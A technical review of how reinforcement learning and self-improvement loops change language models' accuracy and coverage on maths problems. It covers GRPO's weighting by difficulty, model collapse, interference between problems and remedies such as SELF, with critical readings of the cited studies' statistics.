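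Extra solutions from the model itself are a fairer test because they add no outside knowledge. In the same study, up to 64 extra attempts at each of the harder problems raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on MATH from 11.7% to 14.4%. With up to 128, the model solved more of the training problems, but its accuracy fell to 9.7%. DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 31.1% to 33.1%, then fell to 25.8%. Covering more problems should not have lowered the scores so sharply if missing problems were the main obstacle.

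Guo and colleagues' comparison of sample sizes is also hard to interpret. After one round, the model trained with 16 attempts per problem scored 3.89 points higher than the one trained with 4. After five rounds, it scored 0.39 points lower. On a test of 797 problems, those gaps are about 31 more correct answers and about 3 fewer. The reversal could easily be chance, but the loss of the early advantage is less likely to be. That loss is consistent with the fact that more attempts don't change each problem's expected share of the data. But the model trained with 4 attempts might also have caught up because repeated rounds gave it better and more varied solutions.

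Their results also suggest that a loop can help with hard problems despite the imbalance, though the imbalance may have limited the progress. They tested the model on hard problems with and without the accompanying images. Before training, the images made almost no difference to its accuracy. After self-improvement with no correction for the imbalance, the images made a substantial difference, which suggests that the model had begun to use them to solve some of these problems.

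### How this differs from model collapse

Ding and colleagues took the term "tail narrowing" from research on model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from text that earlier models generated. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. A model first loses information about rare events, the "tails" of its original data. Later, its output looks little like that data and often varies much less.

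The same arithmetic is part of the cause. In a sample of M items, something with a probability below 1/M appears less than once on average. If it doesn't appear, the next model can't learn about it from that sample. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the deterioration with OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for the whole data set, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated this. Perplexity on real text worsened from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it in each generation.

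*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses "tail cutting" for the loss of rare items from generated data and "tail narrowing" for cases where they become rarer. In one experiment, a model learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large divisors are rare among random pairs, and the rarest were missing from the data the model generated. A second model trained on that data failed to learn some divisors that a model trained on the original data had learned. Beyond a certain point, more generated data stopped helping.

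In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, each new model was trained on the previous model's mistakes, whereas a self-improvement loop uses a check to remove wrong answers before training. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, compared checked and unchecked data on a matrix calculation and on summarising news articles. Training on unchecked data produced a model worse than the one that had generated the data, and adding more data didn't help. When the data was checked, even imperfectly, the new model could outperform the generator. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites similar findings, including cases where checked generated data did better than the full human-written data set.

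In the matrix calculation, at least one of fifty candidate answers was within 1% of the correct result for 60.4% of problems. The candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was that close for only 19.2%. The model often produced a good answer without ranking it first, so the check helped by supplying information that the model's probabilities didn't provide.

A self-improvement loop also keeps the same problems, and the model attempts all of them again in each round. A problem missing from one round can therefore return in a later one, whereas a rare kind of text that disappears from an unchecked loop that keeps none of its original data may never return. If a problem's pass rate stays at 0.1, the chance that it is missing from all three of three rounds is only 8%, compared with 43% for a single round. At a pass rate of 0.01, the chance that it is missing from all three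 is still 79%.

Checking outputs doesn't guarantee lasting improvement, though. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed repeated training on checked data in linear regression, a simple statistical model. Checking improved the results at first, but over many rounds the trained model moved towards whatever the checker treated as correct. If the checker was biased, the early gains levelled off and could even reverse. Comparing final answers rarely misjudges the answers themselves, but it lets through some faulty reasoning, which repeated training could reinforce.

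As Yi and colleagues point out, researchers have no agreed definition of model collapse, and some use the term for any decline after training on generated data. *Better, Faster* applies the term to loops that discard wrong answers and keep 1,000 solutions from a stronger model in the training data. In one such loop, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on a single answer per medical question, and its accuracy fell from 38.1% to 36.0% in the first round but recovered to 38.5% by the third. By contrast, the models in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment lost information about their original data that further rounds of the same training could not restore.

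## Why does reinforcement learning improve easy problems first?

Several studies find that models improve first on the easier problems in a training set. In rejection fine-tuning, the more often a model solves a problem, the more training examples that problem supplies. GRPO instead learns from the contrast between right and wrong rollouts on the same problem, so the model learns little from problems it almost always or almost never solves. With GRPO, it should therefore improve fastest on problems of middling difficulty, so the early gains on easier problems need a further explanation.

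### Groups that teach nothing

All n rollouts in a group succeed with probability p^n, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The group is mixed, and so gives GRPO something to learn from, with probability 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n. With eight rollouts per problem, the two methods compare as follows:

| Pass rate | Average number of correct answers for rejection fine-tuning | Chance of a mixed group for GRPO |
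|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 7.9 | 0.08 |

A problem with a pass rate of 0.9 supplies nine times as many examples for rejection fine-tuning as one with a pass rate of 0.1, but the two are equally likely to produce a group with both correct and incorrect answers.

Counting examples overstates the difference between rejection fine-tuning and GRPO. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that a small step on every correct rollout from a fresh sample raises the average reward, which is also the objective of Dr. GRPO. The methods diverge when developers make several passes over a fixed set of correct answers, as they often do in rejection fine-tuning. They also differ in noise. When all eight rollouts on an easy problem are correct, rejection fine-tuning still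 trains on them, and their gradients cancel out only on average, while GRPO ignores the group.

Unanimous groups are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates their frequency from Big-Math, which lists Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each of 215,608 mathematics problems. With eight rollouts per problem, 44% of the groups would be all correct or all incorrect, and with 64 rollouts, 17% still would. The model solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none, so the wasted groups include many easy problems as well as hard ones. Other training sets are harder for the models that learn from them. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in DAPO-MATH-17K, a popular training set, even once in 32 attempts.

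### How much weight each objective gives a problem

Each training method in effect assigns a problem a value that depends on its pass rate, and tries to raise the total value over all problems. If training raises p by a small amount, the total rises by that amount times the slope of the value function. The slope is the problem's weight:

| Objective | Value of a problem | Weight | at p = 0.01 | at p = 0.1 | at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.9 |
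|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (Dr. GRPO) | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Log-likelihood | log p | 1/p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| pass@k, here with k = 8 | 1 − (1 − p)^k | k(1 − p)^(k − 1) | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

Each weight is the slope, with respect to p, of the function that the update raises on average. Subtracting the group's average reward leaves an update that raises p itself on average, so the weight is 1. In a very large group, right-or-wrong rewards have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it changes the weight to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of 2 arcsin √p. The other two weights are the slopes of log p and of the pass@k formula.

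*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposes Dr. GRPO to remove it. Davis and Recht derive the arcsine formula, which other researchers credit to *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025). *RSPO* (2025) derives the weight for pass@k.

Davis and Recht also show that one form of rejection fine-tuning comes close to the log-likelihood objective. This form averages the update over each problem's correct answers, so every solved problem counts equally, however many correct answers it has. Keeping one correct answer per problem has the same effect on average, which is why it reduces the imbalance in the data so much.

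*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, up to a constant, the log-likelihood objective log p behaves like the sum pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 and so on. Average reward keeps only the first term, while the later terms give credit for rare successes. A group of eight rollouts can estimate only the first eight terms, which lowers the weight on a problem with p = 0.01 from 100 to about 7.7.

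### Why a large weight may not be enough

The weight an objective gives a problem measures how much a small rise in p is worth, not how easily training can produce that rise. Easy problems can therefore improve first even though three of the four objectives give hard problems more weight than problems of medium difficulty.

Suppose each problem has its own adjustable number, and p is an S-shaped (logistic) function of that number. Changing the number changes p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. The push on a problem is therefore its weight times p(1 − p). With average reward, the push is 25 times weaker at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. With GRPO it is five times weaker, and with log-likelihood it is about twice as strong.

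Those figures assume very large groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains why GRPO loses most of its extra emphasis on hard problems when groups are small. Dividing by the standard deviation about triples the update from a group with one success in eight (standard deviation 0.33) and doubles the update from an evenly split group (0.5). In groups of this size, the division can therefore favour the hard problem by a factor of at most 1.5. The paper's formulas imply that it favours a problem with p = 0.01 over one with p = 0.5 by an average factor of about 1.4 with eight rollouts, compared with 5 in a very large group.

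### Why the middle can be the easy end

Under both GRPO and average reward, the push is the same at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9. The results still differ because the problem at 0.9 has little left to improve, while the problem at 0.1 has far to go and progresses slowly. Its low pass rate both weakens the push and makes p respond little to it.

The following table uses the same simplified model, with very large groups. It gives each problem's pass rate at the moment when a problem that started at 0.5 has reached 0.9:

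| Starting pass rate | Average reward | GRPO | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.81 |

With GRPO, when the model has nearly mastered the problem that started at 0.5, the one that started at 0.01 has barely improved. The problems here don't affect each other, so an easy-first order can arise without any conflict between them. If most of a training set is hard for the model, the problems in the middle of the scale are also the easiest ones in the set.

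The calculation predicts that hard problems will still improve, but later. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* simulated 6,000 independent problems of this kind, with starting pass rates taken from Big-Math and eight rollouts per problem. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter had an average pass rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. A real model, however, shares its parameters among all problems, and its training may stop long before the hard ones catch up.

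*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tested how the training objective affects learning by training an image classifier on ImageNet, where the network starts with a very low chance of naming the right category. The network made almost no progress when trained to maximize average reward, even with many samples per image, but it improved steadily when trained on the exact log-likelihood objective.

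Results from language models also fit the prediction that problems of middling difficulty improve first. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on software-engineering tasks. Dr. GRPO raised the model's accuracy mainly by moving tasks from average solve rates to high ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain on level 5 of MATH also fits, because those problems were of middling difficulty for it when training began. When Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a mix of problems it solved about 30% or 60% of the time and problems it almost never solved, it improved on the easier ones first. They attribute the delay on the hard ones to interference between problems, a possible cause that the simplified model leaves out.

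None of these weights helps when p is zero, because the push is then zero too. This may be why Qu and colleagues found that training directly for pass@k didn't make hard problems more solvable.

### Does earlier learning hold a model back?

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers primacy bias as another explanation. This is a trained model's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. On this account, the model improves quickly on problems that suit its existing internal features, and slowly or not at all on problems that need new ones.

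Their first experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, because it let them control what a network learned before reinforcement learning. They trained the network on labelled images in which some digits were much rarer than others. The frequency of the i-th most common digit was proportional to 1/i^β. With β = 1.2, the most common digit appears about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to reward the network for naming the right digit. This second stage used mainly common digits (the easy set), mainly rare digits (the hard set), or all digits equally.

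Training on the easy set or the equal mixture lowered pass@k. Training on the hard set raised it at first, then lowered it as the network got worse at the common digits. Networks that started from random parameters did not show this decline. When the researchers made the first stage more unequal, the network took longer to master the rare digits in the second stage, and training changed fewer of its parameters.

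These delays are consistent with primacy bias, but the arithmetic of mixed groups also predicts them. A network that has seen few examples of a digit will probably name it correctly less often, so more of its groups will contain only wrong answers. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to compare networks with the same starting pass rate on the rare digits but different earlier training.

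### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

If a language model keeps its old features, its behaviour after training should be predictable from small adjustments to the original model. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a linear approximation. They measured how sensitive the original model's outputs were to each parameter, multiplied each sensitivity by that parameter's change during training, and added the results to the original outputs.

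KL divergence measures how much this approximation differs from the trained model. It is 0 when the two give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. For four published models trained with reinforcement learning, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13. For two models trained on supplied solutions, it was 12.7 and 17.9. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal features much less than training on supplied solutions did.

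The researchers also report that reinforcement learning leaves more parameters unchanged than supervised training does, but their figures are mixed. The share of unchanged parameters was 46% to 80% in the four reinforcement learning models, compared with 3% and 70% in the two supervised models. Two of the reinforcement learning models were below 70%.

The linear approximation is good evidence that reinforcement learning changed these models only slightly, but weaker evidence that old features prevented larger changes. Any model resembles its linear approximation if its parameters have moved little, and the supervised models may have moved further because they were trained longer or more intensely. The comparison also doesn't divide problems by difficulty, so on its own it can't show that staying close to the original model favours easy problems.

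### Training on only the easy or only the hard problems

To connect the idea to difficulty, Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They sampled 64 answers per problem from the trained model, removed the problems it never solved, and sorted the rest into difficulty groups by how often the model solved them. They then trained a separate copy of the original model on each group, using 16 rollouts per problem.

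Training clearly improved results on the easier groups of problems but did very little for the harder ones, even in a copy of the model that practised only hard problems. Hard problems also produced smaller updates than easy ones.

The sorting exaggerates this result because the researchers grouped problems by the trained model's accuracy. The hard group therefore contains problems where a full run of GRPO had already made little progress, and a second run would probably do no better.

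The tests on other problem sets don't depend on this sorting in the same way. The table gives pass@128, in per cent, after 512 training steps, along with a later run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that left out the easy-only copy:

| Model and training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, all | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 |
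| Qwen2.5-3B, hard only | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, easy only | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 61.01 | 51.37 | 91.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, all | 50.36 | 51.04 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hard only | 57.8 | 51.61 | 89.1 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on hard problems expands what a model can solve, while training on easy ones reduces it. When trained only on hard problems, Qwen gained 1.1 points on OlympiadBench and 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500, on MATH-500, but did slightly worse than the original model on Minerva. The same training lowered Llama's pass@128 by 3.2 points on OlympiadBench and 2.2 on MATH-500. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so chance could easily account for the small gains.

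Training on hard problems beats training on the full set more consistently, in all six comparisons and by up to 7.4 points, for Llama on OlympiadBench. But training on hard problems may have preserved the models' abilities only because it changed the models less. Hard problems produce fewer mixed groups and smaller updates, so 512 steps on them are less training than 512 steps on the full set. A fairer comparison would match the runs by how far each had moved from the original model.

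### What longer training on hard problems did

When the researchers extended Qwen's training on only hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, its overall pass@k and its average accuracy on MATH-500 both fell. They interpret the drop in accuracy as forgetting of easy problems. The linear approximation also became less accurate as the model moved further from its starting point.

On problems that the original model had never solved, however, pass@128 rose steadily during hard-only training, and training on the full set produced no comparable rise. Some increase would occur even without learning, because a model that fails a very hard problem in one set of attempts may solve it in the next. But chance wouldn't make the score keep rising from checkpoint to checkpoint, so the steady rise is the study's best evidence that the model was learning to solve new problems. It also means that overall pass@k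 can fall while a model makes progress on its hardest problems.

### Sudden jumps on unsolved problems

A model can go many training steps without producing a correct rollout on a hard problem, then suddenly start producing them. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies these changes.

GRPO's group comparison would by itself make some of the improvement abrupt. With eight rollouts per visit, a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 needs about 13 visits on average to produce its first success, and one with a pass rate of 0.001 needs about 125. That first success then has a strong effect, because a single correct rollout among eight gets an advantage of about 2.65, compared with 1 for a correct rollout in an evenly split group. If the update raises the pass rate, the next success comes sooner on average.

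Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps, using the same 1,024 problems and eight rollouts per problem at each step. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was correct. They then took the model from the step at which the most problems went from unsolved to solved and continued training it twice, varying only the random sampling of rollouts.

Averaged over three runs, the first continuation gained 120 training problems and lost 116 that the model had solved before. The second gained about 118 and lost about 103. The researchers call the first one better because it gained more problems and did so slightly earlier, but the second had the larger net gain, about 15 problems compared with 4.

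Many of these jumps may not reflect learning at all. A model with a constant pass rate of 0.01 on a problem has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Across two such tests, the problem has a 25% chance of going from unsolved to solved, and the same chance of going from solved to unsolved. Random variation therefore produces roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, which is close to what the researchers found on the training problems. On the MATH-Beyond benchmark, gains clearly outnumbered losses (12 against about 5 in the first continuation), though these numbers are small.

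The study also looked for early signs that a problem was about to become solvable. Near the beginning of failed attempts at such problems, the model tended to have more plausible choices for the next token than it did in failed attempts at problems that stayed unsolved. The researchers found a similar but weak pattern when Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on programming problems. A measure of this early uncertainty was higher for a problem the model was about to solve than for one it wasn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

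Under standard GRPO, until the model first solves a problem during training, only training on other problems can raise its pass rate on that problem, and that training could also lower it.

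## How can learning one problem make a model worse at another?

The same parameters produce all of a language model's answers, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of every other answer, usually by a tiny amount. These side effects can be helpful or harmful. When an update helps with one problem but makes correct answers to another less likely, this is called negative interference.

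### How an update spreads

An answer's gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, giving how fast the answer's log-probability changes as that parameter increases. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, use gradients to estimate how a small training step on one answer affects another:

change in log-probability ≈ learning rate × inner product of the two gradients × advantage.

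The inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. It is positive if parameter changes that make one answer more likely tend to make the other more likely too, and negative if they tend to make the other less likely.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The gradient of the log-probability is (1, 0) for the correct answer to problem A and (−0.6, 0.8) for the correct answer to problem B. Their inner product is 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an advantage of 1, one training step on A's answer raises its log-probability by 0.1 and lowers that of B's answer by 0.06, which makes B's answer about 6% less likely.

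Training on B at the same time can offset this loss. If both answers have an advantage of 1, each gains 0.1 from its own update and loses 0.06 from the other's, so both still improve by 0.04. B gets worse only if its own update is less than 0.6 times as strong as A's. That is likely when B is very hard, because most groups of rollouts on B then contain no correct answer and produce no update.

Wrong answers have a negative advantage, so training makes them less likely. It also makes any correct answer with a similar gradient less likely. *ResRL* (2026) analyses this case and uses the model's internal representations to estimate how similar the gradients are, because calculating full gradients for every token takes too much compute in large training runs.

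Side effects can also cancel out. In a model with billions of parameters, two unrelated gradients are usually almost perpendicular. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) measured gradients in five models and found that the effects of errors were specific to individual problems and cancelled across a batch, while training reinforced structure that many problems share. The paper studied rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, not whether this harmed other problems, but its results suggest that lasting interference comes mainly from habits that many answers share.

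### Ray interference

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that such conflicts can stall reinforcement learning. The effect is named after the ray fish because one of the paper's diagrams looks like one.

The paper's simplest example has two tasks and two actions. Action 1 earns the reward in task 1, and action 2 earns it in task 2. The learner has one parameter for each task and a third, shared parameter. Raising the shared parameter makes action 1 more likely in both tasks, which helps on task 1 but hurts on task 2. The cosine similarity of the two tasks' gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, is always −0.5.

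Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates on the two tasks, and write a₁ for p₁(1 − p₁) and a₂ for p₂(1 − p₂). Under on-policy training, p₁ changes at a rate proportional to

2a₁² − a₁a₂.

The first term comes from practice on task 1 and the second from practice on task 2, so the success rate on task 1 falls whenever a₁ is less than half of a₂. If the learner starts with success rates of 0.1 on task 1 and 0.5 on task 2, the rate on task 1 falls to about 0.08 and starts to recover only when the rate on task 2 reaches about 0.8.

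In the simplified model of independent problems, the learner improved later on a hard problem than on an easy one. Here, it first gets worse at the hard problem, which further slows its later progress there. The result is a plateau, a period when the learner has mastered one task and has barely begun to improve on the other. When Schaul and colleagues increased the number of tasks to eight, the learner picked up the later ones one at a time, and each wait was much longer than the one before.

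These plateaus require both conflicting gradients and a learner whose training data depends on its own success. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers trained a separate network for each task, and also when the researchers kept the shared parameter but trained directly on the correct actions. The researchers also note that many complex reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus, and that learning one task can help with another.

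### When the hard problem wins

Interference can also favour the hard problem, depending on the training objective. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) uses interference to explain why training for pass@k sometimes raises pass@k but lowers pass@1. On any single problem, training for pass@k and training for pass@1 push the model in the same direction. They can conflict only when the updates from several problems are added together, because training for pass@k weights hard problems much more heavily.

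The two-parameter example can show both outcomes. Let the easy problem have a pass rate of 0.5 and the hard one 0.1. Their pass-rate gradients point in the same directions as before, but the hard one is only 0.36 times as long, which is the ratio of 0.1 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.5. With a step of 0.1, the approximate changes in pass rate are:

| Objective | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | +0.078 | −0.009 |
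| pass@8 | −0.076 | +0.048 |

Training to maximize average reward makes the model better at the easy problem but worse at the hard one. Training to maximize pass@8 makes it better at the hard problem, but pass@1 drops more on the easy problem than it rises on the hard one, so average pass@1 falls.

### Measuring interference during GRPO

Nguyen, La and colleagues looked for negative interference in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained each model with GRPO for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they sampled four answers to each problem from the base model. They then tracked how training changed the log-probability of the correct answers, and counted a decrease as negative interference.

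Updates lowered these log-probabilities more as training went on. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 over four benchmarks rose, while pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. The researchers also compared pairs of checkpoints from the same training run. Pairs with a larger drop in the log-probability of correct answers to the test problems usually had a larger drop in pass@128 too. The researchers describe this correlation as strong and conclude that interference is a key cause of the loss of coverage.

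The log-probabilities probably fell mostly because the model was training on other problems. With 64 problems per step, 500 steps include about 32,000 problems, counting repeats, so the model trained on a typical problem about once or not at all. But a correlation between checkpoints is weak evidence that interference caused the loss of coverage. Both quantities drift during training, so checkpoints that are further apart will tend to differ more in both.

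A particular worked solution can also become less likely without the model getting worse at the problem. In the castle problem, a model can find the 88 ruins among the 220 castles and halve that number, or halve 220 first and take 40% of 110. If it switches from using both methods equally to always using the first, the second becomes very unlikely, but the model still gets 44. A drop in this measure could therefore mean that the model has lost the ability to solve a problem, or only one of several ways to solve it. Tracking pass rates on problems left out of training would help tell these cases apart.

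The researchers also compared the 64 MATH-500 problems on which accuracy rose most with the 64 on which it fell most. Correct answers had been more predictable to the base model in the first group. The researchers call this pattern "winner-take-all", because training strengthens correct answers that were already likely and weakens others. But the base model must have sometimes solved the problems in the second group, since a pass rate of zero can't fall. The predictability of an answer's wording is also only a rough guide to how often a model solves the problem.

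### From code to words

In the study's most concrete example of a side effect, the Qwen models changed how they solved problems. At first they answered some questions by writing Python code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and the models gradually moved almost entirely to it. They also did so on the test problems, including the Minerva benchmark, where code had initially been more accurate.

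On Minerva, the share of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.91% to 60.66%. Nguyen, La and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of code. But the share it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 11.60% to 29.40%, so the model still became much more reliable overall despite the change in method.

Many problems can be solved by writing code, so training on one set of problems could affect others by changing how often the model does so. However, the study shows only that code use and coverage fell together. A direct test would be to make the trained model write code again and check whether it can solve the problems it lost. The loss of code also can't explain every decline, because the researchers report the switch away from code only for the Qwen models, and Llama lost coverage on three of the four benchmarks.

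### Why the usual safeguards miss it

Clipping is one of two common features of reinforcement learning meant to keep a model from changing too much. It stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved beyond a set limit, 20% in these experiments, from its value when the model wrote the rollout. Clipping applies only to tokens in the current batch, so it doesn't directly restrain side effects on other problems. The researchers found that changes beyond the limit remained about as common as before in the training batch but became steadily more common among answers sampled from the base model.

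The second is a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model. The usual form, reverse KL, averages over the answers the trained model gives, so answers it has stopped giving barely count. Suppose the base model uses each of two methods half the time, and the trained model uses the first 99% of the time. Reverse KL is then 0.64, and would reach only 0.69 if the second method disappeared. Forward KL, which averages over the base model's answers, is already 1.61 and grows without limit as the second method disappears.

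Nguyen, La and colleagues ran GRPO without a KL penalty, so their experiments didn't test their theoretical argument against reverse KL. A strong enough KL penalty, forward or reverse, would also keep the model close to its starting point.

### Training only on problems the model gets wrong

The researchers' remedy, called SELF, trains only on problems where the model's greedy answer is wrong, and adds a forward KL penalty. The table gives pass@1, followed by pass@k at the largest k tested on each benchmark, in per cent:

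| Model and benchmark | Base model | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 9.73 / 75.86 | 15.16 / 67.77 | 14.33 / 80.94 |
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 4.45 / 67.80 | 8.50 / 64.05 | 8.05 / 69.45 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 58.83 / 95.58 | 72.67 / 95.0 | 71.0 / 96.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Minerva | 16.82 / 70.67 | 23.96 / 65.07 | 23.14 / 68.75 |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 16.94 / 81.83 | 27.95 / 84.77 | 25.81 / 89.62 |
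| Qwen 7B, AIME 2025 | 6.97 / 67.57 | 14.13 / 58.60 | 14.62 / 72.0 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 59.71 / 96.0 | 80.36 / 92.8 | 79.82 / 97.80 |
| Qwen 7B, Minerva | 11.60 / 66.91 | 29.40 / 60.66 | 30.42 / 71.70 |
| Llama 3B, AIME 2024 | 3.53 / 53.7 | 11.76 / 49.25 | 13.30 / 51.69 |
| Llama 3B, AIME 2025 | 0.32 / 48.22 | 0.38 / 25.28 | 0.65 / 51.83 |
| Llama 3B, MATH-500 | 26.61 / 91.4 | 54.06 / 88.2 | 52.12 / 91.0 |
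| Llama 3B, Minerva | 8.25 / 49.26 | 15.81 / 50.73 | 17.0 / 57.35 |

GRPO raised pass@1 in all twelve comparisons with the base model and lowered coverage in ten. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, pass@1 doubled from 6.97% to 14.13%, while coverage fell from 67.57% to 58.60%. The two exceptions are the same model on AIME 2024 and Llama on Minerva, where both measures rose. Some of the differences are small. Each AIME exam has 30 problems, so the 9-point fall on AIME 2025 amounts to about three problems.

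SELF had better coverage than GRPO in all twelve comparisons and better than the base model in nine. Its pass@1 was higher than GRPO's in five comparisons and lower in seven, by at most about two points. It took about as long to run as GRPO, because skipping solved problems saved enough time to offset generating the extra greedy answers.

These results show that the combination preserves coverage, but not which part of it is responsible. SELF also reduced the researchers' measure of negative interference. That reduction was almost guaranteed, because the forward KL penalty raises the probability of the base model's answers and the measure tracks the probability of the correct ones.

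### Mixing easy and hard problems

Qu and colleagues tested interference by changing the training problems. They collected 256 hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, then trained copies of the model with and without easier problems in the mix. The results, in per cent, were:

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
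|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7.42 | 48.13 |
| 256 hard | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22 | 23.81 | 57.19 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 |

Adding easy problems to the training mix improved the model's results on AIME 2025 but left it much worse at the hard training problems than training on hard problems alone did. The researchers attribute this to ray interference. With every mix, though, the model still did better on the hard problems than it had before training.

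Part of the difference may come from less practice on the hard problems. The paper lists a single batch size and number of steps for its reinforcement learning runs. If every mix used these settings, hard problems made up all of the training in the first run, half in the second and about a fifth in the third. But less practice alone wouldn't easily explain why, when 256 easy problems were added, pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first and then levelled off below the score from hard-only training.

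A smaller experiment used one hard problem and one easy one. The model took much longer to learn the hard problem when it also trained on an unrelated easy problem than when it trained on the hard problem alone. A related easy problem caused less delay. Qu and colleagues judged how related two problems were by comparing numerical representations of their texts, and chose easy problems that the base model solved about equally often.

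The paper is inconsistent about whether training with the related easy problem was better than training with no easy problem. The main text describes a slight speed-up, but a figure caption describes learning that took many more steps. The comparison between the related and unrelated easy problems is more useful. In both cases the hard problem shared training with one easy problem, and the two easy problems were similarly difficult, so less practice on the hard problem can't explain the difference.

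This comes closer to showing cause and effect than a correlation between checkpoints does, because the researchers chose the easy problem and observed what followed. But a test with so few problems depends heavily on luck. The model can't start learning the hard problem until it happens to solve it once, and at a constant pass rate the standard deviation of that wait is about as large as its average. Measuring how large the effect usually is would take many runs with different pairs of problems.

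### What changes inside the model

Hard problems can also cause harm when the model does learn them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* sorted MATH training problems by whether the base model solved them in all eight attempts (easy), some (medium) or none (hard), and trained a separate copy on each group. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.1% on five benchmarks before training. It averaged 43.0% after training on easy problems, 47.6% after training on medium ones and 35.5% after training on hard ones. The study of primacy bias also found that long training on only hard problems lowered accuracy on MATH-500.

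The researchers examined the internal activity of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents this activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as words that introduce a conclusion. They trained the autoencoder on a copy of the model that had practised on all the problems, then used it unchanged to compare the other copies. They scored each feature by how strongly and selectively it responded to words associated with reasoning.

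Training on hard problems suppressed the most reasoning features, while training on medium problems strengthened the most features and suppressed relatively few. Hard problems also produced 35 new reasoning features that didn't appear with the other groups, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. Some of the 35 promoted words such as "implies" and "assume", but the researchers think most of the ones they couldn't interpret are statistical artefacts.

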